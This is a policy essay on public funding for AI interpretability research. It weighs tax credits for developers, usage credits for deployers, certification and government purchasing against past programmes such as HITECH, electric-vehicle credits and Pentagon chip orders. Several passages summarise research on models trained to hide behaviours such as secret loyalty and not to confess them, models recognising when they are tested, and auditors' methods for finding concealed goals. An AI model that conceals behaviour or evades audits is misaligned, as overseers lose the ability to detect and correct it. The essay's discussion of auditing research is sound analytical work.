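Another design would avoid the question of computing costs. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of safety researchers' salaries. At a 21 percent tax rate, this would save 10.5 cents per dollar of salary. Payroll records are easier to check than the use of a shared cluster, although companies could still relabel other teams as safety teams. The incentive would also shrink as AI agents took over more of the research. The post's author doubts that the idea is promising.

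Refundability matters for incentives even at a developer with plenty of cash. If a loss-making developer has to wait five years to use a flat 25 percent credit, each extra dollar it spends on research earns a credit worth only 15.5 cents in today's money. Alphabet, which can use the credit at once, would get the full 25 cents. A refundable credit would be worth the same to both companies.

### How narrow should the credit be?

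A broad credit is easier to claim but gives interpretability no special advantage. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a dollar spent on data privacy or fairness earns the same 25 cents as a dollar spent on interpretability. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion across the eight areas it covers, including $100 million on interpretability, and every area has an elasticity of 1. The credit would cost $312.5 million and produce $25 million of extra interpretability research, or 8 cents per public dollar. The other research might also be worthwhile, but companies already need some of it, such as protection against hackers, for their own business.

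A narrow credit would need a definition that still works as the field changes. Between 2024 and 2026, leading teams moved away from sparse autoencoders toward new methods, so a law that listed approved techniques would have been outdated almost immediately. A safer definition would cover research that examines a model's internals to explain or predict its behaviour, and exclude projects judged mainly by whether they raise scores on capability tests. This wouldn't settle the hard cases, but it would keep out most ordinary product work.

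Ten years is also a long time to subsidize such a young field. A comparable bill from Representative Joseph Neguse would give small businesses a 10 percent credit for research on fentanyl and certain other dangerous drugs (congress.wiki, 2025). It would require the Government Accountability Office to report after five years on how much of the credit companies had used and what kinds of research it had supported. For interpretability, even five years may be too long to wait for such a review.

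### What should a developer have to publish?

The publication rule is the strongest part of the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, because it would let other companies and universities use the findings. Haykel adds that publication lets outsiders judge whether the credit is supporting meaningful research. The rule would also discourage some relabelling of capabilities research as interpretability, because few developers would reveal a valuable way of making models more capable in exchange for a credit of 25 cents on the dollar.

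The rule's effect depends on what a company would have published anyway. Anthropic already publishes many of its methods, so the rule would be a small burden on it and change little. A company that prefers to keep its findings secret would subtract the value of secrecy from the credit. If secrecy is worth 10 cents per dollar of research, the real incentive falls from 25 cents to 15.

The obvious way for a company to get around the rule is to redact its findings. Some findings need protection, such as a precise description of how to switch off a model's safeguards, but a company could use security as an excuse to hide whatever is commercially useful. A certifier would have to see the full results and approve each redaction. The rule should also require code, data and enough detail for others to repeat the experiments, since AI can now produce a respectable-looking paper for almost nothing.

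By contrast, the requirement for a public safety framework now adds little. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks in 2025, and California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026.

### Who would decide what qualifies?

The IRS could let companies classify their own research and audit some of them later, as it does for the general credit. According to the summary of Eyal and Arbel's draft on Arbel's website, the agency could draw on its experience evaluating research claims and require detailed safety documentation. However, the IRS has lost many of the engineers with that experience, and Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel recognised in the draft that tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI.

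Approval in advance, as with orphan drugs, would suit a credit with perhaps a few dozen claimants. Before starting each large project, a developer would describe it: which model it will examine, what it wants to explain, and how it will separate the project's staff time and computing from other work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could judge whether the project is interpretability research, and the IRS would check the costs. This would make it much harder for a finance department to relabel last year's projects as interpretability research. Small projects would need a simpler route, because researchers shouldn't have to wait months to try a promising idea.

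The certifier would still have to find people who can tell a serious interpretability project from relabeled capability work. Many of them work for the companies that would claim the credit. University researchers could review the projects instead, but they would have to read confidential plans from companies that may later want to hire them.

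## Would a credit for deployers create demand for interpretable AI?

A credit for deployers would also need a certifier, but the certifier would judge finished AI systems instead of research plans. The hope is that if the credit pays deployers to choose interpretable AI, developers will do the research needed to supply it, without officials having to inspect research budgets.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes tax credits for "adopters of interpretable AI, such as downstream deployers", without further detail. Arbel describes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals that subscribe to certified AI services. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and Arbel's example is a credit of 10 percent per token. Certification would cover four properties:

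- robustness to adversarial inputs, which someone has written to make the model fail
- resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals
- interpretability of the model's core reasoning
- safeguards against autonomous misuse

The certifier would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel's earlier draft mentioned standards from NIST or ISO, the international standards body. Poor interpretability would keep a system from being certified if it had to pass on all four properties, but if the certifier averaged its scores, the developer could make up for it with better protection against jailbreaks.

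### How would a customer's credit reach a research budget?

Suppose a deployer spends $10 million a year on AI and would receive a $1 million tax credit for using a certified system. If the law reduces its deduction for that spending in the usual way, the credit is worth as much as $1 million of extra profit before tax. A company that saves or earns $30 million a year from AI should then accept a certified system that is up to 3.3 percent less useful than the best alternative. If AI is worth $100 million a year to the company, the limit falls to 1 percent.

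The credit would therefore have the most influence where a weaker model is good enough. A company might switch systems for summarising meetings, but a hospital that relies on AI for difficult diagnoses would lose too much by switching. The deployer would also have to pay to test the new system and rebuild its software around it. If that costs $500,000, it would use up half of the first year's credit.

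A credit per token also rewards inefficiency. If a certified model needs 10 percent more tokens to do the same work at the same price per token, the deployer pays $11 million instead of $10 million, gets back $1.1 million and still saves $100,000. The Treasury has then spent $1 million on extra tokens that did no additional work.

The deployer also has to be able to use the credit. Non-profit hospitals and universities would get nothing unless the credit were refundable.

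Certification pays for the developer if it brings in enough extra sales. Suppose qualifying costs $50 million a year and the developer makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would need $125 million of extra sales to break even, which would take 13 more customers the size of the deployer above. The developer could also raise its price. If the certified system cost 5 percent more, the deployer would pay $10.5 million, get back $1.05 million and still save $550,000, and the developer would collect another $500,000.

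Judging by these sums, even a modest credit could interest a large developer. But the developer will spend the $50 million on interpretability only if that is the cheapest way to get the certificate, which depends on what the certifier measures.

### What makes one AI system more interpretable than another?

Energy labels, which Arbel uses as a model, depend on something testers can measure. NTIA's *market development*, part of a Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, describes how companies can put the ENERGY STAR label on products that meet strict energy-efficiency requirements. A meter can show which of two refrigerators uses less electricity to keep the same food equally cold, but there is no such meter for interpretability.

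One reason is that people want explanations for different purposes. A rejected borrower wants to know what counted against the application, while a safety auditor wants to know whether the model has a hidden objective. A model could be easy to explain for one purpose and hard to explain for the other.

Interpretability depends on the available tools as well as on the model. When Anthropic published the J-lens, other companies' models became easier to interpret, though nobody had changed them. If the certifier counted every available tool, Anthropic's research would raise its rivals' ratings too. If it counted only each developer's own tools, the credit would reward developers for keeping good methods secret, unless it came with a rule requiring them to publish those methods.

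The Federation cites the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as an example of a possible metric. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks: simple arithmetic, identifying which person in a sentence receives something, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It uses small models whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The largest has 8 billion parameters.

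Half of the benchmark tests how well a method can find a "circuit", meaning the parts of a model that do a particular task. Researchers replace the activity of everything outside the proposed circuit with activity from a different input. If the circuit is right, the model should behave much as before. The score is:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and "nothing" means the researchers have replaced every part. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of many sizes, so a method does well if it finds small circuits that account for most of the behaviour.

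The other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular idea, such as the carried 1 in addition. The researchers give the model 17 + 25, which requires a carry, but replace the value the method identified as the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which doesn't require a carry. If the method found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search, the method that did best on this half overall, produced the predicted answer in at most 65 percent of such cases in Meta's Llama 3.1 and 35 percent in Google's Gemma 2. Gemma may have scored lower because it doesn't add by carrying, rather than because it is less interpretable. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude didn't add by carrying. A model can fail this test because the researchers guessed wrongly about how it works, even if another explanation would fit it perfectly.

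Mueller and colleagues keep the model and the task fixed so that they can compare methods fairly. Researchers can use their leaderboards to choose a tool. The team also found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than a model's raw components for locating ideas. But a bank can't use the leaderboards or this finding to decide which model to buy.

### Do newer tests come closer to rating a product?

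*Pando* (2026) describes the evaluation of interpretability methods as fragmented and tests whether the methods help people find out something they want to know. It scores each method by how much it improves predictions of a model's behaviour, compared with studying only the model's inputs and outputs. This comparison matters because a skilled questioner can often learn a great deal about a model without examining its internals.

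For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent without examining the model's internals. Tools that used the internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

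The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They had planted some behaviours using documents that described them and others using example conversations. The best tool succeeded on more than 80 percent of attempts with the document-trained models but gave little advantage on conversation-trained models that had undergone the stronger training against confession.

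This is closer to a product rating, because it shows that some models are harder to audit than others. It also shows why a certificate would soon be out of date. The models all started from the same two base models, and further training was enough to change how easily an investigator could find a hidden behaviour. A developer's next update could have the same effect, and so could a deployer's further training on its own data.

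However, Sheshadri and colleagues could measure the investigator's success rate only because they knew which behaviours they had hidden. If an auditor finds nothing in a commercial model, the model may have no hidden behaviours, or the auditor may have missed them. A certifier could ask a developer to plant behaviours in a copy of its model and see whether outsiders find them, but outsiders who find planted behaviours may still miss ones that arise naturally.

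*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 read a piece of code that picks a random number and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two values in the code were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some trials, the predicting AI could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved its predictions in these trials. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom revealed that the prompt caused the behaviour. One tool's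 output included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the change to the prompt changed the behaviour.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify interpretability by how well it predicts behaviour, but it doesn't show that interpretability is useless. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read the model's activity but not change it. Their experiment would have excluded the method that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising a test, because that method worked by changing the model's activity.

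### What could a certifier check instead?

The easiest rule would require a developer to publish an audit of its own model, explaining how it used interpretability before release and what it found. Every leading developer could probably write such a report within months, and those that looked least carefully would have the fewest problems to disclose. The rule would produce useful information if the certifier set the questions, such as whether the model's internal activity showed that it recognised when it was being tested, but it would still reward developers more for publishing an audit than for doing it well.

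A second approach would certify any model that outside researchers can examine. Bau and colleagues want NIST to set up a working group on technical standards for such access. Verifying access would be much easier than measuring understanding, because a certifier would only have to confirm that qualified researchers could do specified things to the model within a reasonable time.

The law would need to specify how much access is enough. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes exposing hidden behaviours by retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this worked even when the researchers didn't know what triggered the behaviour. An outsider who could only send prompts or read the model's internal activity couldn't use the method. The paper adds that researchers still need to compare it with other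 auditing tools, so a law shouldn't name it, but the results are a good reason to require access for retraining part of a model as well as inspecting it.

Models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek R1, would immediately meet an access rule, while an American developer that does not release its model for download would first have to build a secure system for outside researchers. Congress would be unlikely to accept a tax credit that made Chinese models cheaper for American companies, so it would probably exclude them. The credit would then leave out some of the models that researchers can study most freely.

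The most demanding rule would require a model to pass a test. If the test were whether an observer could predict the model's behaviour, a very predictable model could pass without anyone understanding its internals. If the test counted only how much interpretability tools improved the predictions, none of the three tools in the 2026 experiment would have earned a certificate. Developers could also train for the test. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on examples made models much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and the improvement extended to kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. This skill could be valuable, but a developer could improve it without learning anything about how the model works.

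Requiring outside access is the best of these rules for now. It would relieve an existing shortage, and a developer can't satisfy it with paperwork, though it doesn't measure how interpretable a model is. A certifier could later add a test of planted behaviours if results from such tests turn out to apply to natural behaviours.

### What happened when the government paid hospitals to buy software?

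The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 paid American hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. They had to buy a certified product and show that they were making "meaningful use" of it. In the first stage, doctors had to meet 15 core objectives for recording and reporting clinical information. From 2015, the government cut public insurance payments to clinicians who didn't take part.

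The share of eligible hospitals adopting electronic records each year rose from 3.2 percent before the programme to 14.2 percent afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, it rose from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. The difference between the two increases gives an effect of 7.8 percentage points a year. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Julia Adler-Milstein, who led the study, says that this is the gain "you can attribute to HITECH".

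Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, which makes the comparison imperfect. The ineligible hospitals were of other kinds and had hardly begun to adopt electronic records, so their progress may be a poor guide to what the eligible ones would have done without payment. If the estimate is right, about 45 percent of the yearly adoption would have happened anyway. Probably more than 45 percent of the money was a windfall, since 98 percent of hospitals eventually took part, presumably including many that already had electronic records.

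*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* puts the cost at $21.8 billion for hospitals and $16.2 billion for office-based providers. It also reports that some people saw the scheme as a "check the box" exercise. Hospitals adopted the basic functions, but the payments didn't lead them to adopt more advanced ones, such as exchanging records with other hospitals. The researchers behind the favourable adoption figures also warned of "real challenges" with usability and with getting different systems to work together, Healthcare Dive reported. Other studies have linked the new systems to burnout among doctors.

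Certification didn't prevent these problems, partly because it took place before hospitals installed the software. The programme also required tests of how products performed in real use, but these tests "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

A developer could also design its product just to pass the certification test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes how eClinicalWorks, one of the largest sellers of electronic health records software, allegedly did this. Its software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the government alleged that the company had typed in only the 16 codes needed to pass the test. The company settled without any finding of liability. A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the lawsuit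 and received about $30 million of the settlement. An AI credit could offer the same kind of reward to encourage customers and employees to report false certificates, since they see how the system behaves after certification.

The health records programme also offers some evidence on whether paying customers to adopt a product leads to investment in it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (Lite, Gordon and Stern, 2020) examined venture capital, the money investors put into young private companies. Health IT companies raised $2.7 billion of it between 2000 and the passage of the act, and $6.2 billion between then and August 2018. Their venture funding grew by 13 percent a year, compared with 6.9 percent for venture capital as a whole.

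This fits the theory, but Lite and colleagues don't claim that the act caused the increase. A larger share of health IT deals went to companies at the earliest stage after 2009, but the same happened with other IT deals, so cheaper cloud computing may explain that change better than the subsidy. The study also doesn't show whether the money paid for better records or just for whatever functions the government chose to reward. Complaints about usability continued, so an AI developer might likewise invest heavily in passing the test without making its model much easier to understand.

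### How many electric car buyers would have bought one anyway?

Tax credits for electric vehicles give a better idea of the windfall. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a buyer could receive $7,500 for choosing an eligible vehicle. *The Effects of “Buy American”* (Allcott, Kane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 72 to 84 percent of the people who received a credit would have chosen an electric vehicle without it. The government therefore spent between $26,500 and $36,500 for each additional electric vehicle. The lower figure is roughly consistent with 28 percent of buyers responding to the credit, since $7,500 divided by 0.28 is about $26,800.

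An earlier federal credit for electric vehicles had a similar record. Xing, Leard and Li found in *What Does an Electric Vehicle Replace?* that it raised sales by 29 percent, but that 70 percent of the credits went to households that would have bought an electric vehicle anyway.

A credit can be good policy even if it produces a large windfall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the 2022 credits produced $1.11 of benefits within the United States for each dollar of public money, compared with having no credits. This is partly because money paid to someone who would have bought the car anyway still benefits that person. The estimate also counts lower carbon emissions and higher profits for American manufacturers. The same calculation isn't yet possible for a certified AI system because nobody knows how much harm its certification would prevent.

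The vehicle credits are also relevant to Arbel's claim that a usage credit would influence foreign developers. Arbel argues that Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy incentives, and that AI developers abroad would do the same. This is plausible for a developer that sells a lot to American companies, but the essay gives no figures for how much those manufacturers changed their products.

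Many foreign manufacturers found that leasing was an easier way to benefit from the electric vehicle credits. A car had to be assembled in North America to earn its buyer a credit, but the rule didn't apply to leased cars. Among vehicles assembled elsewhere, the share that customers leased rose by about 50 percentage points. The loophole did little to increase the number of electric vehicles and produced only 45 to 68 cents of benefit per dollar. Congress ended the credits in September 2025, after three years, and the study doesn't estimate how manufacturers would have redesigned their cars over a longer period. It does show that customers and sellers can change their contracts much faster than manufacturers can change the product.

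Many deployers buy office software that has a model inside it and never pay the developer directly. A credit that excluded this software would miss much of the market. But if the credit covered it, the seller could route a few simple tasks through a certified model, use a different one for everything else, and advertise the whole subscription as eligible. To detect this, the tax authority would need records of which model handled each token.

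### What if every leading model qualified?

Suppose American deployers spend $10 billion a year on AI models, and only one developer's models qualify for a 10 percent credit. If the credit raises that developer's market share from 30 to 40 percent, the Treasury pays $400 million a year. Three quarters of that goes to customers the developer already had, about the same share as with electric vehicles. But the developer gains $1 billion in annual sales, which gives it a strong reason to qualify.

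Its rivals would then have a strong reason to qualify. Once every leading model is certified, each developer may be back to its original market share, and the credit costs $1 billion a year. The public benefit depends on how much research the developers had to do to qualify. If they all met the standard already, the $1 billion is a windfall, except for any part that pays for extra use of AI due to the lower price. That extra use would raise developers' revenue, which they could spend on making models more capable.

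If three developers each had to spend an extra $50 million a year on interpretability to qualify, the credit would produce $150 million of research, or 15 cents per public dollar. Paying the developers directly would produce about 28 cents per dollar, even with the low elasticity found for large firms. For the deployer credit to match that, each developer would have to spend an extra $93 million a year, which would nearly double the $100 million interpretability budget of the developer in the earlier example.

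A usage credit is expensive because the government pays a percentage of everything deployers spend on AI, most of which has nothing to do with interpretability. A lower rate would cost less but give deployers less reason to switch. Congress could instead limit the credit to a deployer's first year with a certified system, which would help cover the cost of switching without subsidizing the same deployers indefinitely. However, some deployers would then change systems every year to keep receiving the credit.

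Arbel's plan to update the requirements once or twice a year could keep the credit from going to every model. But a deployer then couldn't count on its $1 million, because the system it had just spent months installing might lose its certificate at the next update. A longer guarantee would solve that problem, but the Treasury would have to keep paying for systems that no longer met the standard.

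## When has government buying first increased private research?

A government can also create demand by buying a product itself instead of paying others to buy it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests "buyer-of-first-resort mechanisms" for interpretability tools but doesn't define the phrase. Belenzon and Cioaca's *Buyers of First Resort* (2022) applies it to American agencies' laser purchases in the 1960s. Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, demonstrated a working laser in May 1960, but private markets took many years to develop. In the meantime, agencies bought lasers for measurement and communication, which let company laboratories improve the technology and increase production. In 1969 the Defense Department still accounted for 63.4 percent of the laser market.

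The table compares first purchases like these with three arrangements that governments often use alongside them.

| Arrangement | What the government promises | When | Who loses if the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing preference | To favour products with a certain feature when it buys | Usually once such products are on sale | The seller, which had no promised order |
| Research contract | To pay for research work | Before the work starts | Mostly the government, which pays for the work either way |
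| First purchase | To order an early version of the product | Usually once a prototype exists | Both, because the seller must deliver but may have received part of the money |
| Advance market commitment | To pay a set price for a set amount that meets a specification | Before the product exists, or before companies build factories for it | The seller, which gets nothing until the product passes |

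When the government buys first, it also gets a product for its money, which it doesn't get from a tax credit for research a company would have done anyway. If an order for lasers has no effect on research, the agency still has the lasers, though they are only useful if it needed them.

### How does an order change a research budget?

Suppose a company has a working prototype and needs $30 million of further research to turn it into a product. The company estimates a 50 percent chance that private customers will want the product. If they do, it will earn $40 million from them after production costs. Its expected earnings are $20 million, less than the research would cost, so it drops the project.

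Now suppose a government agency places an order that will earn the company $8 million in profit. Expected earnings rise to $28 million, still less than the $30 million the research would cost. But other buyers may take the agency's order as evidence that the product works. If that raises the chance of private sales from 50 to 60 percent, expected earnings reach $32 million and the company funds the research.

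The same order would have changed nothing if the company had expected an 80 percent chance of private sales from the start, because it would already have expected to earn $32 million. First purchases therefore help products with an uncertain private market much more than products that are about to sell well anyway.

A first buyer often pays a high price too, because early units are expensive to make. Costs fall as workers and engineers gain experience, so if one customer pays for the early units, the company can later sell the product to everyone else at a price they will accept.

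### Did the Pentagon create the market for integrated circuits?

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, describes how the American armed services funded research in the 1950s to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on modules of tiny components, the Navy worked on "thin-film" circuits, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit didn't fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funding, but he knew the government was interested, and the company apparently had only military customers in mind.

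Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Then in 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The table shows sales in millions of dollars, from Slomovic's figures.

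| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share | Private purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government never cut its purchases during these years, but its share fell because private customers started buying as prices fell sharply. According to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), early circuits had cost more than $100, while Fairchild Semiconductor was selling a simple one for 99 cents. The economist John Tilton put the average price at $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968. At those prices, the industry sold about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and about 134 million in 1968.

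Military buyers paid roughly twice as much as private ones for semiconductor devices in the middle and late 1950s, and they again paid high prices for the first integrated circuits. They also paid companies while work was in progress and told them in detail how the devices performed. They wanted at least two companies to be able to make each part, so knowledge spread from one supplier to another.

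One missile order led directly to important private research. In 1958 Fairchild agreed to supply the first Minuteman with transistors hundreds of times more reliable than any then available (Price 2015, *Procuring Innovation*). But even a light tap with a pencil could shake loose specks of metal inside its transistors and cause a short circuit. Fairchild solved the problem with the planar process, which leaves a protective layer of oxide over the silicon. Robert Noyce, one of the company's founders, then realised that the same process would let factories produce integrated circuits, which until then had been made by hand.

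The orders seem to have done more for invention than the research money did. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT report that found almost no major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence-funded project. But she doubts that the orders were necessary, because the Bell telephone system would probably have used transistors for switching calls anyway, and computers would eventually have become complex enough to need integrated circuits. On this view, government support at best created the industry a few years early. That could still be valuable for interpretability, because the Federation argues that understanding may otherwise arrive a few years too late.

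### Did the vaccine commitment speed up research or only supply?

The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that the commitment was meant to solve a "hold-up" problem. Once a company has paid for its research and factory, a large buyer can push the price down towards the cost of producing one more dose. A company that foresees this invests too little or doesn't develop the vaccine at all. A promise to pay more, made before the company invests, removes much of that risk.

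Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each also received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a subsidy on top of that price for its first doses. The share was proportional to how much of the projected need of 200 million doses a year the company promised to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the need, which entitled each to $225 million.

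The link to capacity was important. If the donors had just added a subsidy to each dose, a company with no competitors could have collected the entire fund with a small factory. A larger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.

By 2018 the vaccine was reaching nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137.

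None of this shows that the commitment produced more research. A pneumococcal vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues call this a "technologically close" target, where the main task is getting companies to build enough capacity. They also accept that nobody knows whether or when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment.

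The evidence on supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus. Gavi bought both for poor countries over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had caught up only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this compares just two vaccines, and the three economists had helped to design the commitment. The outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* thought the estimates needed further checks.

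The clearest sign of an effect on research came only in 2019, when a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified for the programme at a reported $2 a dose, with $262 million of the fund remaining. The prospect of that money may have encouraged the company to enter, but the company had also received substantial research funding. So the record supports using advance commitments to get a nearly finished product made in quantity. This case doesn't test whether they can bring about a product that nobody yet knows how to make, which was the original idea for malaria.

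### What did Operation Warp Speed pay for?

The terms of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, varied by company. Pfizer took no research money from it. The government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer would have borne its own development costs, though its partner BioNTech later received research funding from the German government.

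The government gave Moderna about $955 million for development, including trials, and separately ordered 100 million doses for $1.525 billion. Together, that came to $24.80 per dose. Moderna had never brought a product to market and, unlike Pfizer, couldn't easily have paid for large trials itself.

American regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020. That is consistent with the evidence from tax credits that companies short of cash respond most to help with their costs. A rich company may need only a buyer. But two companies in a pandemic are a poor test, because both could expect every government to want a vaccine that worked. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, review this programme and the pneumococcal one, and conclude that advance commitments hold strong promise but need other measures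 alongside them.

### Do private buyers follow the government?

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) tested whether a government's purchases influence private ones. Some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED, which awards points for features such as efficient use of water and energy. The rules didn't apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of these cities with 180 that had no such rule, matching them on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment.

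Between 2001 and 2008, private developers in cities with a rule registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification per year under the rule, an increase of about 30 percent. Private registrations also rose by 12 percent in neighbouring cities without a rule. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from city officials favouring private developers who built green.

The most likely explanation is that the rules gave architects and contractors guaranteed work on city buildings, and so a reason to learn the standard before developers wanted it. Without that work, they had little reason to learn it, and developers had little reason to want it while few people knew how to build to it. The number of professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by 22 percent in cities with a rule, although that estimate is less certain. Greater awareness of LEED is a less likely explanation, because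 the effect on developers was no larger in cities with more environmentally minded residents, where awareness should have mattered more.

The result is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel look at changes over time. Private registrations grew faster in the cities after they adopted a rule, but the difference could have been due to chance. It was statistically clear only among the larger group of neighbouring cities, where professionals had also begun to seek accreditation at a higher rate before the rules took effect, perhaps because they had heard the rules were coming.

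These rules gave preference to a standard that already existed, so they are evidence that a public customer can attract private customers, but not that it leads companies to invent anything. Private developers also had a financial reason to adopt the standard, because other studies had found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their findings where the government buys only a small share or where the product has few direct benefits.

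### What do thousands of contracts show?

Belenzon and Cioaca looked for the effect across the American economy. They matched federal contracts to 4,520 publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2015, and counted scientific papers to measure research and patents to measure product development. The government may choose companies that are already doing well or badly, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used changes in agencies' budgets and the shift in priorities after the Cold War to predict which companies would win more contracts for reasons unrelated to their own research.

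Companies that won more research contracts published more papers but did not file more patents. Companies invested in science partly to get the product orders that often followed a research contract. Of the companies that won a research contract, 78 percent later received at least one product order without competing for it, compared with 32 percent of companies that never won one. The published version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), also finds that research contracts led companies to invest more in their own science.

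Two details make this effect unusually relevant to AI developers. It was stronger at larger companies, probably because only they could fill the orders that followed, whereas tax credits have a stronger effect at smaller companies. It was also stronger for papers that rivals used in their patents but the company's own patents didn't cite, which is the kind of research companies have least reason to pay for themselves.

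The effect has since weakened. Between 1980 and 2015, the share of federal product contracts that agencies awarded without competition fell from 78 to 49 percent. Congress wanted lower prices and more transparency. Competition helps with both, but it also lets a cheaper rival win the order after another company has done the research. In *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca argue that combining the research and production contracts can give the government better quality at a lower total cost, if the company that does the research can also make the product.

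Other studies found similar results but measured slightly different things. Slavtchev and Wiederhold, in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, compared American states and found that private research rose when federal purchases shifted from ordinary goods towards high-technology ones, though some of that research may have moved from other states. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence spending across rich countries and found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research raised privately funded research by roughly 5 percent. Because they studied research funding, their result provides little evidence about the effect of purchases on their own.

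### How much should the government specify?

An advance commitment needs a specification, but a detailed one can do harm. Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied US Air Force awards to small companies in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025). In "conventional" competitions, the Air Force named the technology it wanted. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a request for a way to measure "the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In "open" competitions, which began in 2018 and ran alongside the conventional ones, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

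Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more technology that the military adopted. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and made the Air Force more dependent on companies already in the programme. Howell and colleagues also find signs that openness had an effect beyond attracting different companies.

The study covers research awards rather than orders, so it doesn't show that a purchase should have no specification. The history of the integrated circuit suggests that a buyer should specify the performance it needs and let the supplier choose the method. The armed services funded research on technical approaches they had chosen themselves and missed the one that worked. The Minuteman programme specified how rarely a transistor could fail, left the method to Fairchild, and got the planar process.

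### Is Britain's chip order a fair test?

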